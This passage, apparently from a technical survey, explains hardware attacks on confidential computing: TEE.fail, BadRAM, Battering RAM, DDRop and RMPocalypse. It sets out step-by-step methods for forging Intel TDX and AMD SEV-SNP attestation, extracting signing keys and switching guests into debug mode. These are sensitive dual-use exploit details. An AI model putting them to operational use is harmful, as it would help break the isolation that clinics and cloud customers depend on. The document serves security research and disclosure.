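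The forger also chooses what the quote contains. In the clinic example from the first section, the clinic sends a nonce and waits for evidence. The forger hashes the nonce together with their own public key, puts the result in the report-data field, copies in the launch measurement the clinic expects, and turns the debugging flag off. The clinic's checks all pass, including the nonce check, which only protects against old evidence. The clinic then encrypts its disk key with the forger's public key and sends it.

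A forged quote can also pass a check of the TCB version. Verification software gives a platform the status "UpToDate" if it has all the security updates Intel requires, and the server from which the team took the PCK had them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements and it still verified as UpToDate. A customer who compared the measurement with the expected value would have rejected that quote, but a forger can just as easily write the expected value. According to the essay, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and a forged quote also passed the verification program of Automata, a company that checks Intel quotes on blockchains, in a trial on a test network. Projects on eleven live blockchains can use that program.

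Intel's stronger memory mode, which stores an authentication code beside each memory line, would not have prevented the theft of the signing keys. Intel (2025) recommends the mode as additional protection against interposers that redirect memory traffic, but a passive interposer alters nothing, so every code still matches and the ciphertext still repeats.

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the technique extends to DDR5 platforms with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. That covers the TDX servers on sale when the attack came out. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, so these processors will remain vulnerable to passive interposers for as long as they are in use.

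### Tests on BuilderNet and Secret Network

Chuang and colleagues tried their stolen keys on systems in real use, including BuilderNet, part of the infrastructure around the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum records transactions in blocks, and companies called builders choose which pending transactions go into each block and in what order. A builder who sees that somebody is about to make a large purchase can profit by buying first and selling after that purchase raises the price, a practice called frontrunning.

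BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars in value each month, runs its block-building software in TDs so that machine operators cannot see pending transactions or reorder them for profit. With forged quotes, the researchers could run the software outside a TD and still obtain the network's configuration secrets. CyberInsider reports that these secrets included Ethereum keys and transaction data. A malicious operator who did the same could frontrun users while still passing attestation checks.

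Flashbots, the research organization behind BuilderNet, replied that the team had attacked a non-production instance in a lab. In production, operators may run BuilderNet only in approved clouds, and a machine needs both valid attestation and an allowlisted address. Flashbots concluded that the attack did not apply to its products and did not enable frontrunning.

The researchers showed that a quote alone does not keep a dishonest operator out, and Flashbots did not dispute this. Its defence rests on the allowlist and the physical security of the approved clouds, and TDX provides neither. BuilderNet's users were therefore already trusting Flashbots to choose the operators. Flashbots eventually wants to open the network to anyone, so it is designing a way to prove that a machine is in an approved data center.

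Software fixes to Intel's own enclaves would not solve the whole problem. Intel could in principle rewrite the PCE to mask each temporary value with random data, which would make the dictionary useless. But the team also attacked Secret Network again without using the PCK. Every validator, a computer that checks the network's transactions, keeps the same master key in an SGX enclave. The researchers tapped the bus while one validator's enclave was using its own private key, extracted that key, and used it to obtain the master key, which decrypts the private data of every contract on the network. Unlike WireTap, which forged a quote to obtain Secret's shared seed, this attack did not target Intel's attestation system, so preventing it would also require rewriting Secret's enclave.

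The team also passed off another computer's Nvidia GPU attestation as its own while running the workload without any TEE.

### Guest keys on AMD Zen 5

The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues put an interposer into a Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding and extracted private signing keys from a confidential VM that was signing messages with OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code.

Each SEV-SNP guest has its own memory key, so an attacker cannot fill a dictionary from a second guest as they can from a second SGX enclave. But repetition within the victim's memory can be enough. An attacker recording the bus can tell whether the swap routine in AMD's guidance has exchanged its two numbers, just as a hypervisor on an older server can. Once the attacker knows the nonce, the equation above gives the private key.

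The keys belonged to software inside the guest and did not include the VCEK, with which AMD processors sign attestation reports. The VCEK stays in AMD's secure processor, whereas Intel's PCE and quoting enclave keep their secrets in ordinary memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a 2026 paper on AMD's attestation keys, makes the same distinction. It credits TEE.fail with obtaining the complete PCK on Intel and with finding a way around ciphertext hiding on AMD.

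TEE.fail therefore does not let an attacker forge an AMD attestation report. A report from a tapped Zen 5 server is genuine, and the guest it describes did start on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP enabled, but the report cannot show that someone has fitted a board to the memory slot. If the guest is a web server, an attacker who steals its signing key can impersonate it to visitors. Other guests on the same machine are also exposed if they handle secrets in a form that repeats, but guests on untouched AMD machines are not.

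AMD's bulletin describes the damage as a loss of confidentiality, and AMD plans no mitigation because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

### Why one stolen Intel key matters everywhere

Every Intel platform has its own PCK, so stealing one does not reveal any other. Keysight still classes this kind of theft as "Break Once, Run Everywhere". Customers normally accept a quote from any platform whose certificates lead back to Intel's root authority. They have no list of machines whose keys have secretly leaked, and a quote signed with a stolen key looks exactly like one signed by a genuine enclave.

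An attacker can buy a TDX server, extract its signing key at home, and use that key to forge quotes for software on other computers, so they don't need to tap the server that the customer thinks it is using. A company could sell a "private" service, run it on ordinary machines where it can read everything, and still show each customer a quote that verifies.

Max He judges that the practical effect is smaller for services hosted by large cloud providers, because those providers control and audit physical access to their machines. These controls protect the providers' machines from being tapped, but a forger elsewhere can still claim to be using one of them unless the customer can check the machine's location without relying on the quote. The Ritual developer's essay makes a similar point about bare-metal hosting companies, whose TDX quotes currently look the same as quotes from a server in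 an attacker's garage.

Networks that admit any machine with a valid quote are most at risk. Their members often run servers at home or in rented racks, and each has the physical access and control of the host that the attack requires. If the network gives all members the same secret, as Secret Network does, one dishonest member can expose everyone's data.

Intel can revoke a stolen key that it knows about. The TEE.fail researchers ran a bot that signed fake quotes with a genuine key, and Intel responded by updating its certificate revocation lists. The bot's quotes should now fail for customers who downloaded the lists after the afternoon of November 9, 2025. Customers with older copies will still accept them, as does the sample verification tool that came with the bot. Intel could act because the researchers had made their forgeries public, but it would have no comparable reason to revoke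 a stolen key that an attacker used sparingly.

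## Making two addresses share one memory cell

The boards used in WireTap and TEE.fail only record what crosses the memory bus. An attacker who can also write to a guest's memory can feed the guest old data. To prevent this, TDX and SEV-SNP mainly rely on the processor to control access to the guest's pages. But these controls are based on physical addresses, so an attacker can bypass them by making two addresses reach the same memory cell. If the guest owns one address and the hypervisor owns the other, the hypervisor can reach the guest's data through its own address. This is called memory aliasing.

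### One ignored address bit

A toy memory module has four cells, so two address bits are enough to select one. Suppose the processor has been set up as if the module had eight cells. It sends three bits, and the module ignores the first:

| Address the processor sends | Owner on record | Bits the module uses | Cell reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | Guest | 01 | 01 |
| 101 | Hypervisor | 01 | 01 |
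| 010 | Guest | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | Hypervisor | 10 | 10 |

AMD's reverse map table (RMP) has separate entries for 001 and 101, so the processor lets the hypervisor write to 101. That write changes cell 01, which holds the guest's data. The hypervisor can leave encryption off for its own pages, so reading 101 returns the guest's raw ciphertext, and its writes there reach the cell unaltered. The hypervisor can therefore copy the ciphertext and put it back later.

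### BadRAM: a module that reports twice its size

Every memory module has a serial presence detect (SPD) chip that records the module's size, speed and layout. The BIOS reads this chip at start-up and configures the memory controller to match, but nothing authenticates the contents. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), an attack first disclosed in December 2024, rewrote those contents so that a module reported twice its real size. The processor then used an extra address bit that the module ignored, so two addresses differing only in that bit reached the same memory cell.

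The equipment cost about $10, and the attacker needs to handle the module only once. A cloud employee could do this, or someone in the supply chain could do it before the server is assembled. The module goes back into its slot with no added hardware, and the attacker does the rest in software, using control of the hypervisor. The largest modules have no spare address bit, but servers have many slots and the attack needs only one suitable module.

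Most manufacturers lock the configuration chip, though anyone holding the module can undo the lock. Wilke reports that two Corsair modules had no lock on the relevant data, so privileged software might be able to rewrite it without anyone opening the machine. Both modules were a type that did not fit the team's test servers. A malicious BIOS could create the same aliases by giving the memory controller false values. AMD rated BadRAM's severity for an attacker with local software access and no physical access.

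The researchers attacked SEV-SNP on a server with a third-generation EPYC processor. The RMP is stored unencrypted in ordinary memory, so the hypervisor could edit it through an alias. The researchers swapped two of a guest's pages by changing both the page table and the RMP. They left the acceptance marks in place, so the guest got no warning. An older attack called SEVered had used such swaps to decrypt guest memory, and attacks like it had prompted AMD to develop SEV-SNP. The researchers demonstrated the swap but did not reproduce the full SEVered attack.

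They also overwrote a guest's encrypted data. An attacker without the key cannot choose what new ciphertext will decrypt to, so arbitrary changes only produce random data. Restoring old ciphertext is more useful.

### A genuine signature on a false measurement

The most damaging use of BadRAM was against attestation. While a guest loads, AMD's secure processor keeps the launch measurement in a page of ordinary memory called the guest context. It encrypts all guests' context pages with one key of its own, which changes only when the server restarts. Ciphertext copied from one guest's context page is therefore valid in another's if both pages use the same physical address, which the hypervisor chooses.

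In the clinic example, a dishonest cloud company could proceed as follows:

1. It starts the clinic's software unmodified, copies the encrypted launch measurement through an alias, and shuts the guest down. The clinic has no part in this trial run.
2. It adds a backdoor to the software and starts it as a new guest, with the context page at the same physical address. The secure processor computes a measurement that would expose the change.
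3. Before the launch is complete, the hypervisor overwrites the new measurement with the copied ciphertext.
4. The secure processor decrypts the page, gets the measurement the clinic expects, and includes it in the attestation reports it signs for that guest.

SEV-SNP also lets customers supply the expected measurement in advance, and the secure processor completes the launch only if the actual measurement matches. This check also passes because it happens after step 3.

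Unlike TEE.fail, BadRAM doesn't leak a signing key, so the attacker can get false reports only for guests on the altered server. But AMD's secure processor signs those reports itself, so customers can't detect them by checking the signature, and there is no stolen key for AMD to revoke.

The researchers carried out the whole attack. Their backdoor, in the small start-up environment that requests the disk key, passed the key to the hypervisor. The guest then switched to the full system on the unlocked disk, where the start-up environment was no longer accessible, so the owner could not find the backdoor by logging in.

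### Why Intel's processors resisted

Intel had planned for aliases when it redesigned SGX for servers, a version usually called Scalable SGX. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that the Merkle tree in the original SGX had caught changes made through an alias. Scalable SGX dropped the tree, so Intel needed other defences, and it distinguished two cases.

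An outside-in alias connects an unprotected address to a protected cell, as in the table above. The ownership bit protects against this because it is stored alongside the data, so it applies whichever address the attacker uses. BadRAM reports that reading enclave memory through an alias on a Scalable SGX server returned only zeros.

An inside-in alias makes two protected addresses share one memory cell, so one enclave can reach another's memory. The ownership bit does not prevent this, because it shows only that an enclave wrote the data, not which one. Johnson and colleagues write that Intel could not add hardware to detect these aliases at runtime. Instead, trusted firmware checks the protected region for overlapping addresses during start-up, before SGX can be enabled.

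BadRAM tested this by enlarging the protected region until it contained aliases, and the server no longer started. TDX guests can occupy almost any part of memory, so BadRAM concluded that the TDX check must cover all of it. The TDX server did start with altered memory modules installed, but neither TDX nor SGX would run.

The original SGX has no alias check, and the team's altered memory module worked in a small desktop computer that supports SGX. The integrity tree still prevented the team from replaying data. They could use the aliases only to see which 64-byte lines an enclave had written to, because the ciphertext of those lines changed.

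### A check made once

The researchers reported BadRAM to AMD in February 2024. AMD replied that physical attacks were outside its threat model, but that this one justified a fix because it was cheap to carry out and easy to prevent. AMD's firmware now tests for aliases at start-up as well.

Such a test can be quick because it needs only one check per address bit, or a few dozen for a real module. Trying every address would take far too long. In the toy module, the firmware could write a random value to 001 and then read 101. If it gets the same value back, the module is ignoring the first bit. Wilke's thesis describes this approach, but the team found no documentation of the method Intel uses, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough Intel's check is.

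AMD's fix had to pass through BIOS vendors, server makers and cloud companies, and it takes effect only after a restart. According to Asad and colleagues, the attestation report shows whether the server has completed the alias check. A customer can refuse to use a server that has not.

But the check only tests how memory responds during start-up. If the wiring behaves differently later, the processor still uses the old result. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The BadRAM paper warns that a board on the memory bus could exploit it, but leaves open whether anyone could do so in a realistic attack.

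### Battering RAM: aliases after start-up

Members of the same team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built such a board for about $50 and published the attack, Battering RAM, in the autumn of 2025. The board fits between the memory slot and a DDR4 module. During start-up it passes every signal through unchanged, so the alias check succeeds. Later, the attacker flips a switch and the board starts redirecting protected addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). It manipulates an address line between the processor and the module so that two addresses that differ in one bit reach the same cell.

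KU Leuven says the attack requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard. Unlike a BadRAM module, the attack board has to stay in the machine during the attack, so someone who opens the server and knows what to look for could find it.

Intel and AMD consider the attack out of scope. It affected their processors differently, mainly because the two companies assign memory encryption keys in different ways.

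### One shared key or one per guest

On Scalable SGX, Battering RAM let the researchers read and write arbitrary enclave data in plaintext. All enclaves on a server share one memory key, so an enclave that reads another enclave's ciphertext at its original address gets the correct plaintext.

A simplified sequence shows how an attacker can use this. The victim's secret is at address V, and the attacker runs an enclave of their own at address A:

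1. The board makes A and V reach the same cell. The attacker's enclave reads A, which the ownership bit allows because the reader is an enclave. The processor decrypts the data with the tweak for A, so the result is gibberish, and the attacker saves it.
2. The host shuts the victim down and assigns address V to the attacker's enclave.
3. The enclave writes the gibberish to A. Encrypting it exactly reverses the earlier decryption, so the victim's original ciphertext is back in the shared cell.
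4. The enclave reads V. The key and the tweak are now both correct, and the processor returns the secret.

To plant data in a victim, the attacker first has their own enclave write the chosen data at V and save the ciphertext. Once the victim is using V, the attacker restores that ciphertext.

The enclaves that hold Intel's attestation secrets use the same memory key, and Intel lists SGX attestation keys among the assets at risk. An attacker who can read enclave memory can search it for these keys directly, whereas the WireTap attack first has to recover a signature's nonce from the bus.

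SEV-SNP gives each guest a different key, so the last step of this sequence would again produce gibberish. The attacker can only give a guest back its own old data. This does not directly reveal the contents of memory, but it can still do harm. If a guest counts failed password attempts, for example, restoring the old count after each failure would allow unlimited guesses.

Each guest's memory is encrypted with a separate key, but the secure processor uses a single key of its own for the context pages of every guest. Battering RAM showed that an attacker could again restore an old launch measurement, even on servers with AMD's new alias check, and start a backdoored guest with a valid attestation report. Separate keys still prevent the attacker from directly reading the memory of guests that were launched honestly, but they don't help the owner of a backdoored guest, because the backdoor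 runs inside the guest, where the processor decrypts everything.

### Why DDR5 needs a different attack

Battering RAM works only on DDR4. It can therefore target Scalable SGX on third-generation Xeon servers and SEV-SNP on third-generation EPYC servers, but not TDX servers, which use DDR5.

When a DDR4 processor selects a row of memory cells, each bit of the row's address has its own wire. Holding one wire at a fixed value removes one bit and creates pairs of aliases. DDR5 uses fewer wires and sends each such command in several steps. The same wire carries an address bit and part of the command itself at different moments, so a board that held it fixed would garble the commands and probably crash the machine. The board would have to recognise each command as it passed and change one bit at the right instant, at higher speeds than on DDR4. BadRAM avoids this difficulty because it changes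 only the configuration chip, and the team altered DDR5 modules as easily as DDR4 ones, but the start-up check stops the attack on DDR5 servers.

If someone built an aliasing board for DDR5, TDX in its basic mode would probably fare much as SEV-SNP did. Each trust domain (TD) has its own key, so one TD could not decrypt another's memory. But the ownership bit does not identify which TD wrote a line, so a TD under the attacker's control could save and restore another TD's ciphertext using the gibberish method above.

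Intel's stronger mode should prevent this because each line's authentication code depends partly on the address. A line written through one address therefore fails the check when read through another. Intel offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but does not claim it would stop a board that could restore a line and its matching code together. The next attack, DDRop, works on DDR5 servers by dropping writes instead of creating aliases.

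## Dropping memory writes on DDR5 servers

TDX and SEV-SNP don't check whether the encrypted data in a guest's memory is the latest version. Attackers had exploited this with interposers on older DDR4 servers, but until September 2026 nobody had shown how to do it on the DDR5 servers that run TDX. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, showed how with a small board that drops writes to memory. The processor continues as if it had stored the new data. When it next reads that address from memory, it gets the old data, which still decrypts correctly.

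The attacker must control the hypervisor and needs one short visit to the server to fit the board. After that, the attack runs entirely in software and doesn't require a bug in the victim's guest. A technician or contractor could make the visit, or someone could plant the board while the server is being shipped. The researchers add that law enforcement could compel an operator to grant access to the hardware.

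### How a write disappears

To store data, a processor sends a command and an address over one set of wires and the data over another. Electrical noise can corrupt the command, so the processor adds a parity bit, which in the simplest scheme makes the total number of 1s even. Suppose the command is 1011. It contains three 1s, so the parity bit is 1, making four in total. If noise turns the first bit into a 0, the memory module receives only three 1s and can detect the error because three is odd.

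The module can then detect an error but can't identify which bit changed. Carrying out a garbled command might overwrite the wrong cell, so the module discards the command and signals the error on a separate alert wire, which normally lets the processor recover.

DDRop triggers this safety mechanism on purpose. The board disturbs a write command so that the parity check fails, and it cuts off the alert wire. The module discards the command, and the processor receives no error signal.

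In the earlier four-bit example, the value 1010 at a certain address encrypts to 0111, and 1001 encrypts to 1100. Suppose the guest replaces 1010 with 1001. The processor sends 1100, but the board drops the write, so 0111 stays in memory. Once the hypervisor has pushed the new value out of the processor's cache, the next read returns the old value, 1010.

The start-up checks that defeat BadRAM don't help here, because with this board every address still has a memory cell to itself.

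Dropping writes gives an attacker less freedom than aliasing does. With Battering RAM, the attacker can save a ciphertext and restore it at any time. The DDRop board can only preserve what is already in memory, so the attacker has to make sure in advance that the old contents will be useful.

### Cost, speed and stealth

The parts for one DDRop board and its controller cost $159 when bought for a batch of ten, not counting development or assembly labour. Battering RAM cost about $50 but works only on DDR4. TEE.fail works on DDR5 and cost just under $1,000, mostly because it needs a logic analyzer to record the traffic.

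TEE.fail also required slowing down the server's memory, which an administrator might notice. The DDRop board consists mainly of fast switches and runs at the memory's normal speed. It is compact, and an attacker can install it in minutes. However, it must stay in the server while the attacker drops writes, so a physical inspection could find it.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe DDRop as the first active interposer attack on the DDR5 memory in cloud servers and the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. TEE.fail only read data from such a system. Three of the researchers, Gloor, Jattke and Razavi, had already built a board that changes DDR5 commands in transit. In *REFault*, they used it to study Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of memory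 cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. That board was for UDIMMs, the modules used in desktop computers.

The DDRop team has published its board designs, firmware and attack code, so other attackers can skip most of the development work not included in the $159 figure.

### Planting entries in a TDX page table

On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to corrupt the encrypted page table that the TDX module keeps for a guest's private memory. When the table needs more space, the hypervisor gives the module another page of physical memory. The module fills this page with empty entries and replaces them with real ones as the guest receives memory.

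If the board drops the writes that create the empty entries, the page's old contents become part of the page table. To exploit this, the attacker runs a trust domain (TD) of their own on the server and arranges for those old contents to be forged entries. The forgeries must decrypt correctly under that TD's key at that physical address. The simplest way to achieve this is to have the TD write them itself:

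1. The attacker's TD writes the forged entries into a page of its ordinary private memory, and the processor encrypts them with the TD's key.
2. The hypervisor takes back that physical page and offers it to the TDX module as a new page-table page for the same TD.
3. The module writes empty entries, and the board drops those writes.
4. The TD uses an address that this part of the table covers. The processor decrypts the forged entries and follows them.

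A forged entry might link the TD's page 5 to physical page 900, which belongs to somebody else. The TDX module keeps a record of which TD owns each physical page, but it consults that record only when the module itself changes a page table. When a guest reads or writes memory, the processor follows the table without checking the record.

A page-table page holds 512 entries in 64 lines of 64 bytes. An attacker can reach a chosen page with one forged entry, so in principle they need to block the write to only one of those lines. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe the technique as fully deterministic, so it doesn't depend on luck or precise timing.

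The attacker's TD can now reach any physical address, including other guests' memory and the TDX module's records about them. But the processor still applies the key of the attacker's TD, so another guest's data decrypts to gibberish, and the attacker cannot choose what that guest will see after an overwrite. The attacker can still undo a change by saving the gibberish beforehand and writing it back later, as in the Battering RAM attack on SGX.

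### Switching a victim into debug mode

TDX has a debug mode that lets developers inspect a TD during testing. In this mode, the hypervisor can use the TDX module to read or change the TD's memory in plaintext. A one-bit flag controls whether the module allows this. The flag is off in production, and the quote includes it so customers can check.

The module stores the flag in the TD's control structure, a set of memory pages that holds the TD's settings and status. The hypervisor supplies those pages, so it knows where they are. A review of TDX by Google (2023) had already listed control structures as possible targets for memory corruption.

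The attacker uses a forged page-table entry to reach the victim's control structure, saves the block containing the debug flag, and writes different data over it. When the module later decrypts this data with the victim's key, the result is effectively random. Debug mode turns on if the flag's bit is 1, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success.

If an attempt fails, the attacker can write another value and try again. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

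1 − (1/2)^n

The chance of success is 75% after two attempts, 87.5% after three, about 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. The attacker needs two attempts on average. This calculation assumes that failed attempts do no lasting harm, but each one also scrambles the rest of the 16-byte block, and a bad value there could stop the guest before the attacker restores the block.

Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in plaintext. The attacker then restores the saved ciphertext, which turns debug mode off again, and the victim keeps running.

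The clinic checked the debug flag before it sent any patient records, and the quote was accurate at the time. A quote issued after the attack would also correctly show that debug mode was off. The clinic could detect the change only if it received a new quote while the flag was on, and the hypervisor can pause the guest during that time.

### Overwriting the launch measurement

The second attack targets a TD that the attacker launched. The processor encrypts the TD's control structure, which contains the launch measurement (MRTD), with the TD's own key. The TD can therefore use a forged page-table entry to read its measurement in plaintext and replace it with any value.

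A dishonest cloud company could use this against the clinic by starting a backdoored copy of the clinic's software. The TDX module measures the copy correctly, which would expose the backdoor, but the TD then overwrites the measurement with the one the clinic expects. When the clinic sends its nonce, the TD requests a report. The module includes the false measurement in the report, and Intel's quoting enclave signs it. The clinic's checks all pass, so it sends its disk key to a TD that the company can read.

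The four registers that record software loaded after launch don't prevent the attack, because the guest's own software fills them in. A backdoored guest can submit the hashes of the genuine programs while loading different ones.

In the equivalent BadRAM attack on SEV-SNP, the attacker had to copy the encrypted measurement from a trial run of the clinic's genuine software. On TDX, the attacker needs only the expected measurement, which many services publish so that customers can check it.

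### Logical and cryptographic integrity

The debug-mode attack works only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity, which relies on the ownership bit alone. Intel (2026) defines logical integrity as TDX running with only the multi-key version of its memory encryption. The ownership bit doesn't identify which TD wrote a line, so it is still correct after the attacker's TD overwrites part of the victim's control structure, and the processor accepts the line.

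Operators can switch to the stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, which adds an authentication code to each line. Intel says the integrity value is 29 bits long, which is probably the 28-bit code plus the ownership bit. If the processor writes a line with one TD's key and reads it with another's, the check fails. This stops the debug-mode attack and other tampering between guests.

Cryptographic integrity does not detect a dropped write, because the old line stays in memory with its old authentication code and the two still match. The forged page-table entries pass the integrity check for the same reason. The attacker's TD can then overwrite its own measurement. The processor uses that TD's key for both the write and the later read, so the false value has a valid code.

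| | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for each 64-byte line | Ownership bit | Ownership bit and authentication code |
| Dropped write | Not detected | Not detected |
| Forged entries in the attacker's page table | Accepted | Accepted |
| Switching a victim to debug mode | Possible | Blocked |
| Forging the attacker's own launch measurement | Possible | Possible |

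If the clinic's genuine guest is already running when somebody fits the board, cryptographic integrity should protect its records from the debug-mode attack. But the clinic relies on the quote to know that the guest is genuine. Even with cryptographic integrity, a cloud company that is dishonest from the start can present a backdoored guest instead, and the clinic will send its records there.

### SEV-SNP and Scalable SGX

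DDRop also works on SEV-SNP and Scalable SGX. The researchers report interfering with protected guests on AMD, but they claim to have forged attestation only on TDX.

AMD's stated aim is that a guest reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception. After a dropped write, the guest instead gets an older value and no exception. The harm depends on what the guest was doing. If a program overwrites a secret key with zeros after using it, a dropped write leaves the key in memory. If an administrator withdraws a user's access, the old permission could stay in force. *CacheWarp* had earlier produced stale data in SEV-SNP guests using software alone, by discarding changes from the processor's cache before they reached memory.

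The result may be weaker on SEV-SNP partly because of its design. The hypervisor already controls a guest's page table, so an attacker gains little by forging entries in it, and the processor checks every translation against the reverse map table (RMP). TDX does no such check when a guest accesses memory, so a single false entry in the trusted page table can expose any page.

Battering RAM forged SEV-SNP attestation reports on DDR4 servers by copying an old encrypted measurement over a new one. The DDRop board cannot copy anything into memory, so this method does not carry over directly to DDR5.

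Dropped writes should be more useful to an attacker on Scalable SGX than on SEV-SNP, because SGX enclaves share a memory key. Data that one enclave leaves in a page can therefore decrypt correctly for the next enclave that uses the page. Intel plans to retire SGX in favour of TDX after its Diamond Rapids server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. SGX still matters to TDX customers on current servers, because an SGX enclave signs their quotes.

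### How the forgery differs from a stolen key

TEE.fail gives the attacker a signing key that can sign made-up quotes on any computer. In DDRop, Intel's own enclave signs the quote on a genuine processor, and the attacker does not extract Intel's keys. The firmware version and nonce are correct. Only the launch measurement is false, so checking the signature more carefully would not expose the forgery.

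The attacker needs the altered server for every new quote, whereas a thief with a copied key can discard the server. But a single altered server can still make another computer appear genuine, because the attacker's TD sets the report-data field and can put that computer's public key in it. A customer would then send secrets to that computer, which might not have a TEE at all.

If a security update gives a server new signing keys, customers can stop accepting the old ones, which makes a stolen copy useless. But on a server with a DDRop board, Intel's enclave would sign the next false measurement with the new key. Intel could revoke that server's certificate if it knew about the board, but nothing in the quotes would reveal it.

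A list of approved machines is also less useful against DDRop. The allowlist that Flashbots uses for BuilderNet can exclude someone who forges quotes with a stolen key on a computer at home, but if an attacker fits a DDRop board to a server inside an approved data center, the server's false quotes come from an address on the list.

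## Corrupting AMD's secure start-up from software

BadRAM edited AMD's reverse map table (RMP) through an altered memory module. Researchers at ETH Zurich have since found five ways to defeat SEV-SNP's access control with software alone. Three of them, RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior, work while the server is turning SEV-SNP on, before the RMP can protect anything. The other two, BreakFAST and Staleus, exploit the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor, as do Fabricked and Mior.

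### A table that guards itself

The RMP uses 16 bytes per page, so it takes up 16 gigabytes on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. That is far too large to keep on the processor (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025, *RMPocalypse*). The table therefore sits in ordinary memory and has to protect its own pages as well as the guests'.

Suppose a toy server has 16 pages of memory, numbered 0 to 15, and each page has room for four RMP entries. The table then fills four pages, here pages 4 to 7:

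| Page holding part of the RMP | Pages its entries protect |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 3 |
| 5 | 4 to 7 |
| 6 | 8 to 11 |
| 7 | 12 to 15 |

The four entries in page 5 protect the whole table, and one of them protects page 5 itself. If a hypervisor can change that entry to mark page 5 as its own, it can write to page 5 and release pages 4, 6 and 7 as well. It can then rewrite any entry. A real page holds 256 entries and a real table has many more pages, so the attacker repeats the step, working outwards from the first page until the whole table is writable.

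When a server switches SEV-SNP on, the hypervisor sets aside memory for the RMP and has the secure processor fill in the table, which took 234 milliseconds on the researchers' machine. The RMP can't protect anything until it is filled in, so something else has to keep the main cores from writing to that memory in the meantime.

### A write that waits in the cache

AMD's firmware source code describes two barriers for this purpose. One should stop the main cores from issuing writes to the RMP. The other, at the memory controller, silently discards any writes that reach it. Once the RMP is complete, the secure processor lifts the barrier at the memory controller and the cores start checking every access against the RMP.

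Schlüter and Shinde tested the barriers by writing to the table from a main core during start-up. Writes that went straight to the memory controller failed, so the second barrier worked. Writes that stayed in the core's cache eventually got through, and after ruling out other explanations, the researchers concluded that the first barrier was not active. RMPocalypse exploits the gap as follows:

1. During start-up, the hypervisor writes a false entry to an address inside the RMP. The entry stays in the cache, so the memory controller never sees it.
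2. The secure processor writes the correct table to memory. If this displaces the false entry from the cache, the hypervisor writes it again.
3. The secure processor finishes and lifts the barrier at the memory controller.
4. The hypervisor empties the cache, and the false entry overwrites the correct one in memory.

The new RMP checks don't stop step 4. The attack's website, *RMPocalypse* (2025), explains that the processor makes those checks before a write enters the cache and treats everything already in the cache as having passed them.

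The attacker needs to overwrite only 8 bytes, half of an entry. If those bytes belong to the entry that protects its own page, this one write removes the protection of the entire table. Schlüter and Shinde confirmed the attack on one Zen 3, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor, which covers every generation that supports SEV-SNP. They could not find out why the first barrier was missing, because the secure processor's operating system is closed source.

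The attacker has to control the hypervisor when SEV-SNP starts, which happens before any confidential VM can run. A dishonest cloud company always has that control. An intruder who breaks into a server already running guests would have to wait for SEV-SNP to start again or force it to restart.

### From one entry to a guest's memory

Once the hypervisor can change the RMP, it can assign itself any page and write to it. The most useful target is the guest context page, which BadRAM also attacked. This page holds the launch measurement and the guest's policy, including the flag that permits debugging. It has no authentication code, so only the RMP prevents tampering.

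The hypervisor switches on debug mode by scrambling the block that contains the flag. Each try has a 50% chance of success, as in the DDRop attack on TDX. Ten tries are almost always enough and take at most 7.2 milliseconds. The hypervisor can then have the secure processor decrypt any page of the guest's memory or encrypt new data into it. Afterwards it restores the original ciphertext, and the guest gets no notice that its policy has changed.

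The attack forges attestation as BadRAM did, by copying an honest guest's encrypted measurement over a backdoored guest's. A guest's request for a report passes through the hypervisor on its way to the secure processor, so the hypervisor can conveniently make the copy then.

Schlüter and Shinde also changed guests without using debug mode. They saved a guest's encrypted registers, let the guest run for a few seconds and then restored the old registers, which returned a counter in the guest to its earlier value. In another test, they replaced part of the guest's operating system with their own code. They had no key to encrypt this code, so they sent it to the guest in a network packet, then used the page-move command described under Heracles to make the secure processor encrypt it for the right address. They saved the ciphertext, returned the pages to their places and wrote the ciphertext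 over the original code. The moves and the overwrite took about 5 milliseconds. In this test, the guest revealed where it had stored the packet. A real attacker would have to find the packet, which earlier research has shown to be possible.

### The network inside the chip

An AMD server processor consists of several small chips in one package. Some hold the main cores, and another connects the cores to memory and devices. AMD calls the network that links these parts the Infinity Fabric. It consists of the Data Fabric, which carries data, and the Control Fabric, which carries settings such as the encryption keys that the secure processor loads into the memory controllers.

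Every request on the Data Fabric has a physical address, but some addresses lead to devices, such as a USB controller, instead of memory. The fabric therefore has two sets of routing rules, one for memory and one for devices. Each rule assigns a range of addresses to a destination.

The device rules depend on what is plugged into the motherboard. AMD cannot know this in advance, but the board's manufacturer does, so AMD lets the BIOS write those rules every time the server starts. The secure processor runs first. It sets up the memory rules, which the BIOS cannot change, and then starts a main core to run the BIOS. When the BIOS finishes, it is supposed to ask the secure processor to lock the device rules too.

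Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that false device rules affect SEV-SNP, even though it keeps all its important data in memory. This makes the division of labour unsafe, because AMD treats the BIOS as hostile. The fabric follows the memory rules when a main core requests memory, but looks for a matching device rule first when the secure processor does. An attacker can therefore write a device rule that covers part of memory and diverts whatever the secure processor sends there, while the main cores still reach the real memory at the same addresses.

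### Writes that never reach the table

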